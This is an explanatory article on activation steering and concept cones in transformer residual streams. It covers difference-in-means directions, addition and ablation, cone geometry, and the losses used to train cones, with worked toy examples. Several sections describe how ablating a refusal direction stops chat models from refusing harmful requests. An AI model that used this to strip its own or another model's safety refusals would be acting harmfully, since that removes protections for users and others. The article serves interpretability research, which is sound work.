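# Concept cones: finding and testing multi-dimensional representations of a behaviour in transformer residual streams

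## Steering a model along a single direction

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its internal states while it runs, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. An experimenter picks a direction in the space of these states, pushes the states along it or removes their component along it, and checks whether a behaviour appears or disappears, such as refusing a request or judging a statement to be true. Most work on steering uses one direction per behaviour. Researchers proposed concept cones in 2025 in response to a claim that one direction was enough for refusal. A concept cone is a region of directions that should all control the same behaviour. The two basic tests for cones come from the one-direction method.

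### The residual stream

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers then works on these lists. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Neither part replaces the list that reaches it. Each computes an update and adds it on:

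x′ = x + Attention(x), and then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any point, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the total at each position into probabilities for the next token.

Layers only add to the stream, so a vector inserted at layer 10 stays there until some later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no privileged basis: rotating the whole space, and the matrices that act on it to match, would give the same model. So there is little reason to expect the 417th number in the list to mean anything by itself, and more reason to look for directions, which combine all the numbers.

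The list of numbers at one position and one layer is an activation. It can be pictured as an arrow, or vector, in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. In the Qwen2.5 family of open models, the 1.5-billion-parameter version has 1,536 dimensions and the 14-billion-parameter version has 5,120. The arithmetic is the same as in three dimensions. The dot product of two vectors, written rᵀx, is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If r has length 1, rᵀx measures how far x reaches along r. Dividing the dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 to 1. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero. Moving x along one of them then doesn't change how far it reaches along the other.

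### Difference in means

The usual way to find a direction needs two sets of prompts, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. The experimenter runs the model on all of them, records the activation at the same layer and token position each time, averages within each set and subtracts:

d = (mean of x with the behaviour) − (mean of x without it), and r = d / ‖d‖

where ‖d‖ is the length of d, so that r has length 1.

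True statements such as "Paris is in France" and false ones such as "Paris is in Japan" make a convenient example. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, reported evidence that large enough models represent the truth of such statements linearly, and that the difference in means identifies the truth direction better than other linear methods. Suppose a toy model has a residual stream of three numbers. Two true statements give (4, 5, 1) and (2, 3, 3), with mean (3, 4, 2). Two false ones give (1, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 2), with mean (0, 0, 2). The difference is d = (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third number varies among the true statements, but its average is 2 in both sets, so the third component of d is 0.

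Any average difference between the sets ends up in d, including unwanted ones. If the true statements were also shorter, r would partly represent length. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, guarded against this by pairing prompts. The prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, and averaging over hundreds of pairs cancels much of the remaining unwanted variation. Work on refusal usually contrasts separate collections of harmful and harmless requests, which differ in topic as well as in how the model responds, so the resulting directions may well reflect both differences.

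A theoretical argument supports subtracting means instead of training a classifier. In 2023, EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, published a proof for the case where a model computes a concept from its activations with an unknown linear function. The proof assumes only that this function would predict the experimenter's labels better than a constant guess. Under that assumption, r, the difference in means scaled to length 1, is the direction along which an additive push has the best worst-case effect on the function's output. This makes r a sensible choice when the function is unknown, but it isn't evidence that the function's own direction is r, because any direction within 90 degrees of r could meet the assumption.

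### Addition and ablation

With r in hand there are two things to do to an activation. Addition pushes it along r by a chosen amount α:

x → x + αr

Ablation removes whatever part of it lies along r:

x → x − r rᵀx

In the second formula, rᵀx is a number, the component of x along r, and multiplying r by it gives the vector to subtract. For a new activation x = (2, 1, 3) in the toy model, rᵀx = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Adding αr with α = 5, the length of d, gives (2, 1, 3) + (3, 4, 0) = (5, 5, 3). Ablating r gives (2, 1, 3) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3).

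| | Activation | Dot product with r | Length | Cosine with r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 3.74 | 0.53 |
| After addition, α = 5 | (5, 5, 3) | 7 | 7.68 | 0.91 |
| After ablation | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 | 3.16 | 0 |

Flipping the sign of r turns the push around, but it makes no difference to ablation, because the two minus signs cancel.

In the example, the addition doubled the activation's length as well as turning it towards r. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separated these two effects in seven models. Simple classifiers could detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity about as well from the angle alone as from the full activation, and hardly at all from the length. Length still affected how fluent the steered text was. Choosing α is therefore a compromise between steering strength and text quality,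 and Panickssery and colleagues found that large values degraded the text. α is often set to the length of d, as in the example, which moves the average activation for false statements exactly onto the average for true ones.

Experimenters usually add a vector at one layer but ablate it at all layers. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a vector added once persists, but a component removed at layer 10 can return when layer 11 writes it again. Experimenters tend to choose the layer for addition by sweeping over layers. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, Panickssery and colleagues got the largest effects around layer 13. The choice of token positions varies more. Activation Addition, an early method that takes its vector from a single pair of prompts, adds it at one position, according to the summary in *Creating Steering Vectors via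 Input Optimisation* (2026). Panickssery and colleagues add at every position after the prompt. The refusal experiments mostly add at every position, including those in the prompt, and ablate at every position too.

Ablation also relies on the assumption that zero along r means the behaviour is absent. This holds in the toy model, where the false statements average exactly zero along r. If they had averaged 10 and the true ones 15, ablation would have moved x to a value typical of neither. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, correct for this by adding back the average level of the prompts without the behaviour. On one recurrent network (not a transformer), plain ablation produced gibberish, while their corrected version produced readable text. A model that outputs gibberish has also stopped refusing, so a score that only checks for refusal would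 count it as a success. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, count an intervention as a success only if the response stays coherent.

### Why both tests

Addition tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and ablation gives evidence on whether the model needs it. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose either of two directions, a and b, is enough to trigger the behaviour. Adding a to a neutral prompt switches the behaviour on, but ablating a on a prompt where both are present changes nothing, because b is still there. If the behaviour instead requires a and b together, ablating a switches it off, but adding a alone does nothing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), by Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda, covers the same two cases, as OR and AND gates, for the related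 technique of copying activations from one run of a model into another.

Researchers say that a direction mediates a behaviour when adding it induces the behaviour and ablating it suppresses the behaviour. The term implies a stronger causal claim than some of them want to make. For example, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, run both interventions but say explicitly that they do not use them to establish causal mediation.

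Their caution is reasonable, since neither test is conclusive. A successful addition may work through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, shows how this can happen when an experimenter overwrites the component of an activation along some direction. The direction can combine a part that tracks the property but has no effect on the output with one that affects the output but is normally inactive. Intervening along the combined direction activates the second part, and the result looks as if the experimenter had found the model's own mechanism.

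In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) questions whether ablation removes the information at all. Jiang used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off activations. After ablating the direction a probe had found, Jiang trained a fresh probe on what was left, and it did as well as the first. On a task of tracking whether a string so far contains an odd or even number of ones, the first probe's accuracy was 0.987 and the fresh probe's was 0.988. To see why, suppose an activation stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a second probe can read y from the remaining copy.

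The difference in means avoids this problem. With y equal to 0 or 1, it points along (1, 1), so ablating that direction removes both copies. EleutherAI cites an earlier result by the same group that neutralising the difference in means is necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from recovering a two-valued concept. The guarantee applies to the activations used to compute the means, so it may not hold at other layers or on other kinds of prompt. It also does not cover directions found by optimisation, which is how researchers find cones. Successfully ablating one of those directions shows that the model's behaviour depends on it, but does not show that the information is gone.

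### One direction for refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., June 2024) prompted the work on cones. It studied 13 open chat models from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Developers train such models to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones, and it was unclear what happens inside a model when it refuses. For each model, the team computed differences in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions and chose one direction. Ablating this direction at every layer and position largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones.

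A single subtraction had this effect in 13 models from several developers, a strong result that made refusal the standard test case for later methods. The side effects were small on most general benchmarks but larger on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that the same kind of ablation lowered the TruthfulQA score of Google's Gemma 2 2B from 55.8 to 47.8. The direction seems to affect more than refusal in that model.

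The title of the 2024 paper could mean that at least one direction mediates refusal, or that only one does. The experiments support the first claim well but provide little evidence for or against the second, because the method returns a single vector for each layer and position and does not search for others. Arditi and colleagues described the work as an "existence proof" and left open what the direction means.

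Later papers disagree about whether a single direction fully accounts for refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues searched with gradient descent instead of subtraction and reported several directions, and cones of directions, that mediate refusal. Joad and colleagues call the single-direction account incomplete because different kinds of refusal have different directions. The most recent evidence is more favorable to the original claim. Wang and colleagues find that one direction is enough to control safety refusals in the two models they tested, though they also find that several distinct directions work about equally well.

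So a direction that passes both tests may not be the only one. Working directions might be isolated, so that mixtures of them fail, or they might form a region in which any mixture of two working directions also works. A difference in means cannot distinguish these cases because it yields only one vector.

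## What a concept cone is

Wollschläger and colleagues define a concept cone by its edges. Take k vectors b₁, …, bₖ in the space of the residual stream, each of length 1 and each at right angles to all the others (an orthonormal set). The cone is

R = {λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0}, leaving out the zero vector

and k is its dimension. A single steering direction is a one-dimensional cone. A two-dimensional cone is a quarter of a plane, and a three-dimensional one looks like the corner of a room, spreading out without limit from the point where two walls meet the floor.

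Any k orthonormal vectors define a region of this shape, but it is a concept cone only if every member mediates the same behaviour. For refusal, Wollschläger and colleagues require slightly more than success on the two basic tests. The probability of refusing must also rise steadily with the amount added, and ablation must leave the model's behaviour on harmless prompts intact. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition to true/false judgements, using models that answer "Yes" or "No" to short factual statements. Adding a member of the cone should turn "No" into "Yes" on a false statement, and ablating it should turn "Yes" into "No" on a true one.

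Every direction in a concept cone must induce the behaviour, including those between its edges. Suppose a toy model with three numbers in its residual stream shows a behaviour whenever the first two numbers differ by more than 3. Starting from (0, 0, 2), adding 4 to either of the first two numbers switches the behaviour on. Adding a vector of the same length halfway between those two directions gives about (2.8, 2.8, 2), which leaves the behaviour off because the first two numbers are still equal. So the two directions don't form a concept cone, even though each induces the behaviour by itself.

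### Why the cone has this shape

The coefficients are non-negative because every vector in the cone must pass the addition test. If adding b₁ makes "Yes" more likely, adding −b₁ should make it less likely, so the cone can't contain both vectors. In a mixture such as b₁ − b₂, the two terms have opposing effects, which is why Wollschläger and colleagues exclude negative coefficients.

The edges of a concept cone must be at right angles so that the search doesn't return nearly the same direction several times. Without this rule, finding a cone of several dimensions would show very little. A small change to a direction usually makes a small change to the output, so any direction that controls the behaviour by a clear margin has neighbours that also control it, and k of these neighbours could serve as the edges of a very narrow k-dimensional cone. Right angles alone are easy to get, because two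 random directions in the 1,536 dimensions of Qwen2.5 1.5B are typically almost orthogonal, with a cosine of only about 0.03 in absolute value. It is difficult to find orthogonal directions that all control the behaviour when every direction between them must control it too.

The rule is limiting because it fixes the shape of the region in advance. If the working directions fill only a narrow wedge, there is no two-dimensional cone to find, even though many different directions work. If they fill a wider or rounder region, the cone covers only part of it. The dimension of a cone therefore does not directly measure the region's size. Wollschläger and colleagues also say they cannot rule out that their search missed other regions that mediate refusal.

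The formula allows coefficients of any size, but adding a large vector degrades the text, which limits the λᵢ in practice. Scale doesn't affect ablation, which uses r at length 1. So an experimenter works with the unit vectors in the cone, plus one strength α for addition. The definition excludes the zero vector because adding it does nothing and it has no direction, so it can't be rescaled to length 1.

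### Angles and proportions

Any direction in the span of the basis vectors has k coefficients, and each can be positive or negative. That gives 2ᵏ patterns of signs, and the cone is the one where all of them are positive, so it covers 1/2ᵏ of the directions in its span. Its central direction mixes the edges equally:

c = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ) / √k

The cosine between c and each edge is 1/√k, so the edges move further from the centre as the dimension grows.

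| Dimension k | Share of the span's directions | Cosine of centre with each edge | Average cosine of centre with a random member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

The last column matters for testing. A cone with two or more edges has infinitely many members, so experimenters test a sample. Wollschläger and colleagues test 256 vectors per cone, and Yu and colleagues test 64. A random member of a five-dimensional cone is usually much closer to the centre than an edge is, and only about 3% of members lie within 20 degrees of any edge. A good average over random members can therefore hide an edge that performs poorly. Wollschläger and colleagues report that the basis vectors, which are the cone's edges, tend to degrade first, so they include them separately in training.

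The sampling method can make this worse. Wollschläger and colleagues draw unit vectors uniformly from the cone, while Yu and colleagues draw the coefficients from a uniform distribution and then rescale the vector, which concentrates samples near the centre. If every coefficient has the same range, starting at zero, samples are twice as dense around the centre as at an edge when k is 2, and about 56 times as dense when k is 5. Success rates from the two methods are therefore not quite comparable, and Yu and colleagues' method is the easier test if performance drops towards the edges.

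Ablating a direction has the same effect as ablating its negative, so every ablation result for a cone also holds for its mirror image, with edges −b₁, …, −bₖ. Only adding the vectors to the activations shows which of the two is the cone. An experimenter who ran only ablations on true/false statements would not know whether the vectors pointed towards "Yes" or "No".

### Steering with several directions

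Adding several of the cone's directions at once is equivalent to adding a single member of the cone. For example, 3b₁ + 4b₂ has length 5 and points along 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂, which is also in the cone. Adding b₁ with strength 3 and b₂ with strength 4 is therefore the same as adding that one member with α = 5.

With ablation there is a real choice between removing one member and removing the whole span. Ablating one member works as it does for any single direction. Ablating the span subtracts the component along every edge:

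x → x − b₁b₁ᵀx − b₂b₂ᵀx − … − bₖbₖᵀx

This simple version works because the edges are orthogonal. If two directions overlapped, subtracting their components separately would remove the shared part twice. Wang and colleagues don't require orthogonal directions, so they use a general projection formula that corrects for the overlap.

Take the activation x = (3, 1, 2) and a two-dimensional cone whose edges are the first two axes.

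| What the experimenter ablates | Result | Length of what is left in the span |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 1, 2) | 3.16 |
| First edge | (0, 1, 2) | 1 |
| Second edge | (3, 0, 2) | 3 |
| Central direction | (1, −1, 2) | 1.41 |
| Whole span | (0, 0, 2) | 0 |

For the central direction, c = (0.71, 0.71, 0) and cᵀx is about 2.83, so ablation subtracts (2, 2, 0). Ablating the centre removes the same amount along both edges, which here is too much for the weaker component and changes it from 1 to −1.

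Ablating one member would have removed all of x's component in the span. That component is (3, 1, 0), and ablating its direction leaves (0, 0, 2). But the right member depends on the activation. Ablating the same direction from (1, 3, 2) gives (−0.8, 2.4, 2), which still has most of its component in the span. If a model's activations vary in more than one direction within the span, only ablating the whole span removes all their components in it.

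Ablating one edge generally leaves a component along the others, but in a concept cone the behaviour must still disappear. For example, suppose the behaviour in a toy model appears when the first two numbers add up to more than 3.5, and in x they add up to 4. Ablating the first edge lowers the sum to 1, ablating the second lowers it to 3, and ablating any mixture of the two lowers it to 3 or less. Adding any member of the cone to (0, 0, 2) with α = 4 raises the sum to at least 4. The cone therefore passes both tests, even though the behaviour depends on only one direction, (1, 1, 0). A two-dimensional cone is thus compatible with a single mechanism, and finding out whether the edges act separately takes further experiments.

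Under the same rule, if an activation has equal components along k edges, ablating one edge removes 1/k of the sum, or 20% for five edges. Pushing along one edge still raises the sum by 1/√k as much as an equal push along the centre, or 45% for five edges. Ablation should therefore start to fail at a lower dimension than addition. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this in the Qwen2.5 models, where cone directions still induced refusal at dimensions well above the point where many had stopped suppressing it. Other explanations are possible, including that refusal is easier to trigger than to prevent.

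Ablating the whole span removes more of the activation, so it is riskier. Training a cone limits the side effects of ablating one member at a time, but it does not guarantee that ablating all the edges together will have limited side effects. Wang and colleagues found that removing three or five dimensions from Qwen2.5 3B began to make its answers less coherent. Their directions were not the edges of a trained cone, but ablating those edges together probably carries a similar risk.

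### Cones and linear subspaces

Yu and colleagues sometimes call their cone a subspace, but the subspace is the span of the same basis vectors. The span allows negative coefficients, so it contains −r whenever it contains r. No subspace can meet the condition that adding any member strengthens the behaviour. For example, under the toy rule about sums, the direction of b₁ − b₂ lies in the span, but adding it does nothing because it raises one number by as much as it lowers the other.

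The span also doesn't determine the cone. Rotating the basis vectors within a plane leaves the plane unchanged but changes which directions the cone contains, possibly bringing in some that fail. A claim about a cone therefore has to include its edges and their signs.

Subspaces and cones also have to meet different requirements. To steer with a subspace, Wang and colleagues try various coefficients on validation prompts and keep the combination that works best. This succeeds if the subspace contains one good direction, whatever effect the other dimensions have. In a cone, every non-negative combination has to work, with no selection afterwards. A one-dimensional subspace can therefore be enough to control a behaviour in a model that also has a five-dimensional cone for it, since the first number is how few dimensions suffice and the second is how much room there is for variation.

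A concept cone describes one pole of a concept, while some steering methods cover both. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) describes steering operators built from examples of both poles, which for sentiment would mean positive and negative text together.

### Circular features

Some concepts take up several dimensions for a different reason. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the activations for days of the week and for months each lie in order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position restricts its vertical position, whereas the latitude and longitude of place names could be split into two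 independent numbers.

The angle on this circle encodes the day of the week. Engels and colleagues moved Mistral's activation to points across the circle's plane while it answered questions such as which day is two days from Monday, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. Changing the angle changes the day, for example from Monday to Tuesday, whereas moving between members of a concept cone is supposed to leave the behaviour the same. Two opposite days also can't both belong to a cone, since all its members are within 90 degrees of each other.

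The terminology is also confusing. Engels and colleagues call the circular features linear in one sense, because they fit inside a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear in another, because that subspace has more than one dimension. They note an extra "intensity" direction that changes the circle's radius, so the overall shape is "perhaps best thought of as a cone". The activations themselves form this cone, and moving around it still changes which day of the week is represented.

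Circular features also call for different steering. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from one day of the week to another. The model's predictions jumped between non-neighbouring days when the activations moved along a straight line, but passed through the days in order when they followed a curve fitted through all seven. The straight line between two members of a concept cone stays inside the cone, so steering along it should avoid this problem.

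Recent results cast doubt on whether the circle is continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the steering at an early layer of the same model and found that the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They also tested whether the gaps between days encode the time of day. Steering halfway to the next day moved the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push off the circle moved it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

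A model can also represent months as a circle without using the circle to calculate. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) showed in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition, 6 + 8 = 14, and only then converts 14 into February. When they copied the internal state from the month question into a plain addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The circle is present at the word "August" but not yet at the position and layer where the model computes the sum. This is consistent with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed which day or month the model took as its input. But it means that a clear shape in the activations, whether a circle or a cone, is weak evidence about how the model uses them.

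### Cones in dictionary learning

Research on dictionary learning uses the term "concept cone" in a different sense. Dictionary learning approximates each activation as a mixture of vectors from a learned list, called atoms. In a sparse autoencoder, the most common tool for this, a small network learns the list and the mixture weights, keeping most weights at zero and the rest positive. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, define the concept cone of a dictionary as the set of all non-negative mixtures of its atoms. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses the term in the same way for the reconstructions that a sparse autoencoder can produce.

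The formula for a dictionary cone is almost identical to the one for a steering cone, but the cones differ in most other ways. A dictionary's atoms stand for different concepts, whereas all the edges of a steering cone stand for one behaviour. In an image model, for example, one atom might respond to feathers and another to snow, and a mixture of them describes a picture with both. A dictionary may also have more atoms than the space has dimensions, at any angles to each other. Three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have the whole plane as their cone, which is impossible with orthogonal edges. Finally, a dictionary cone is meant to contain the activations or come close to them, whereas a steering cone is a set of directions for changing activations, which may themselves lie outside the cone, as the activation (3, 1, 2) does in the worked example.

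Rocchi and colleagues studied only image models. They compared sparse autoencoders with concept bottleneck models, which learn their directions from human labels, and measured how much of the labelled directions the autoencoder's cone could reproduce, which they call coverage. For a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet photographs, an untrained autoencoder with random atoms scored 0.87, while a trained one scored 0.17. The trained one was much better at predicting the labelled concepts' activations, so they warn against relying on coverage alone. Their measures compare directions and activations without adding or ablating any directions, so a high score would not show that any vector in the cone can steer a model.

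## Turning a behaviour into a training objective

A difference in means comes from a single subtraction, so there is nothing to adjust if the direction works poorly or if the experimenter wants a second one. A cone search instead starts from random vectors, measures how badly they control the behaviour, and changes them a little at a time to improve that control. The experimenter therefore has to express the behaviour as a loss, a number that is high when a direction fails and low when it succeeds. The loss applies to one direction, and a cone search computes it for many directions in the same region.

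### The two properties

The loss must encode the two properties required of every direction in a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues call them "monotonic scaling" (the behaviour grows steadily with α) and "surgical ablation" (removing the direction removes the behaviour and leaves output on unrelated prompts alone). For true/false judgements, Yu and colleagues measure steady growth by the share of answers that flip. Their definition omits the condition about unrelated prompts, but their training loss includes it.

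A behaviour can grow steadily with α only over a limited range. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours using differences in means. The behaviours typically grew stronger at small values of α, peaked at low to moderate ones and then weakened, while the text became steadily less coherent. Some directions don't follow this pattern. Of the five traits in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), two rose and then collapsed, and one got worse at medium strengths before it improved. For the other two, stronger steering only suppressed the model's usual behaviour.

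The training losses don't test for steady growth, because they use a single value of α. Wollschläger and colleagues set it to the length of the difference in means. A direction could have a low loss at that value and behave erratically at half of it, so the experimenter has to try several values after training.

### Three losses

Training changes only the direction r and leaves the model's weights fixed. At each step, the experimenter runs the model with r added or ablated and computes the loss. Backpropagation then computes how a small change in each entry of r would affect the loss. The experimenter adjusts r slightly to reduce the loss, rescales it to length 1 and repeats.

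For true/false judgements, Yu and colleagues use three losses:

L_add = −(average of log P(Yes) with r added), over false statements

L_abl = −(average of log (1 − P(Yes)) with r ablated), over true statements

L_ret = average of KL(p ‖ pᵣ), over unrelated instructions

The addition loss is low when adding r makes the model answer "Yes" to false statements, and the ablation loss is low when removing r makes it answer "No" to true ones. Both losses are cross-entropies, which here means minus the logarithm of the probability of the target answer. Each loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

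The retain loss compares the model's next-token probabilities before the intervention, p, with those after it, pᵣ. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × log(p / pᵣ) over all possible tokens. It is zero if the intervention changes nothing. Yu and colleagues measure it over 30 tokens of the model's responses to instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday requests. The full objective is a weighted sum:

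L = w₁L_add + w₂L_abl + w₃L_ret

The refusal losses have the same structure, with a retain loss that compares the model's responses to harmless requests with and without ablation. The targets there are passages of text, so the cross-entropy covers many tokens.

### A worked example

Suppose a model given "Oslo is in Portugal" assigns probability 0.81 to "No", 0.09 to "Yes" and 0.10 to all other tokens. Yu and colleagues discard the other tokens and rescale, which gives 0.9 for "No" and 0.1 for "Yes". The table uses invented probabilities for this statement, a true statement and an unrelated instruction.

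| | Addition | Ablation | Retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Oslo is in Portugal." | "Oslo is in Norway." | "Name a colour." |
| Unmodified model | Yes 0.10 | Yes 0.95 | red 0.6, blue 0.3, green 0.1 |
| With r added or ablated | Yes 0.80 | Yes 0.30 | red 0.5, blue 0.3, green 0.2 |
| Loss if r had no effect | −log 0.10 = 2.30 | −log 0.05 = 3.00 | 0 |
| Loss with this r | −log 0.80 = 0.22 | −log 0.70 = 0.36 | 0.6 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2) = 0.04 |

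Yu and colleagues do not report their weights. With the weights Wollschläger and colleagues used for refusal (0.2 for addition, 1 for ablation and 1 for retain), the total is 0.2 × 0.22 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.44, compared with 3.46 for a direction that does nothing.

The logarithm makes training concentrate on answers that have not flipped yet. Raising the target's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.69, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the loss by only 0.12. The retain loss works against the other two losses, since it is lowest for a direction that has no effect. Yu and colleagues reject cones whose basis vectors have a divergence above 0.1, so the value of 0.04 in the example would be acceptable to them.

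Restricting the answers to two tokens makes the losses easy to compute, but it can hide damage to the model's output. If adding r left "Yes" with a probability of 0.008, "No" with 0.002 and meaningless tokens with the remaining 0.99, the forced choice would still give "Yes" a probability of 0.8. The retain loss might not detect this either, because in the refusal experiments it measures only the effects of ablation, and an addition can disrupt the text when an ablation doesn't. The unrestricted output is therefore worth checking too.

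### Prompts and target answers

The model must already judge the statements correctly, because addition is meant to make it accept false statements and can't do so for one it already accepts. Yu and colleagues used simple claims about cities, chemical symbols and classes of animals, which their models almost always judged correctly.

The truth direction a probe finds also depends on the instruction around the statement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on bare statements and on the same statements after a question such as "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost orthogonal in the early and middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Directions from differently worded instructions were much closer to each other. A direction trained on forced Yes/No answers may therefore be very different from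 one extracted from plain text, and the choice between them should depend on which situation the experimenter wants to explain.

Negated statements are useful as well. Poulis and colleagues found that probes in layers 4 to 10 trained on affirmative statements were almost perfect on similar statements but labelled negated ones the wrong way round. Training on both kinds should keep the search from choosing a direction that works only for affirmative statements.

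A more serious problem is that the model should answer "Yes" to exactly the true statements. A direction that only made the model more inclined to say "Yes" would satisfy both the addition and the ablation loss without affecting its judgement of truth. The retain loss would probably not penalise this, since few everyday instructions call for a yes-or-no answer.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) analyses the same ambiguity in probes. If two labels agree on every training example, the data can't show which one the probe learned. Jayabahu adds that steering with the same push on every prompt can't distinguish them either, because a bias towards one answer could produce the same result as a change in what the model represents as true. The remedy for probes, training on examples where the labels disagree, also applies to steering.

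For true/false judgements, this can be as simple as asking some questions the other way round. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) does this for moral judgements, asking both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. Exactly one answer should be "yes", so the two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1, and any excess is a bias towards the word. Suppose adding r raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.8 when the question is whether "Oslo is in Portugal" is true. If r changes the model's judgement, the probability of "Yes" should drop to about 0.2 when the question is whether the statement is false. If this second probability is 0.9 instead, the excess is 0.7 and r mostly promotes the word "Yes".

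Yu and colleagues tried other answer tokens, including "true" and "false", and saw no significant difference. When they lifted the restriction on the output, models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein". Their directions are therefore unlikely to promote only one English token. But a general tendency to agree would also carry over to "true" and "Sí", so the reversed question is still worth asking.

Wording becomes a problem with longer targets, because cross-entropy also penalises correct responses that the model phrases differently. *ChainSearch* (2026), a study of steering towards correct reasoning, reduces this problem by using the model's own answer as the target when it is correct and a reference answer otherwise. Wollschläger and colleagues also use targets specific to each model, because models phrase refusals differently. *OPIUM* (2026) avoids target text altogether by training a steering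 vector to reproduce the internal states that two existing vectors cause at a later layer, with one loss term for each behaviour.

### Layer and token position

Yu and colleagues looked for the best place to intervene by training a single direction at each layer and at each of the last five token positions. They reasoned that if one direction fails at a layer, a cone of several dimensions is unlikely to succeed there. For true statements the model had answered correctly, they measured the share it got wrong after they ablated the direction. This share rose steeply between 60% and 75% of the way through the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models and fell sharply in the last few layers. The effects were strongest at the final token, which is the only position that can draw on the whole prompt.

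The paper's description of ablation is ambiguous. In one place it covers all layers and positions, and in another only the chosen layer. If ablation happens everywhere, the choice of layer can affect the ablation results only through the addition loss. It is also unclear what the choice of position changes when the intervention covers every position. Anyone repeating the search should record these settings.

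There are good reasons to avoid both the early and late layers. In the early layers, the model may not yet represent whether the statement is true. Poulis and colleagues found that directions for simple facts changed a great deal up to the middle layers and then stabilised, while directions for the correctness of arithmetic emerged later. They conclude that no single layer is best for every task, so the range of 60% to 75% is a starting point for factual statements, and other behaviours need their own search.

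A direction applied near the output may act on the answer's words instead of on the judgement behind them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case. It optimised a vector, applied just before the model's final normalisation step, to make words that open a refusal more likely. The vector promoted tokens such as "As" directly, and its cosine with the difference in means was only 0.25.

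The right steering strength can also change quickly from layer to layer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that steering Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features broke down at layer 24, 92% of the way through the model. This is probably because activations there were about 2.5 times as long as at layer 22, and the experiment scaled the steering strength to match. At layer 36 of the 9B model, most features needed larger coefficients than the experiment tested. A layer can look unsuitable only because α is wrong for it, so a fair search over layers would adjust α at each one.

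### Loss weights

Wollschläger and colleagues tested how much the weights matter by varying the balance between the addition and ablation losses in Llama 3 8B, with the two weights summing to 1. The directions controlled refusal about equally well for any addition weight between 0.2 and 0.8, with success rates above 80%. Leaving out either loss made the results much worse. With the addition loss alone, ablating the resulting direction succeeded only about 20% of the time.

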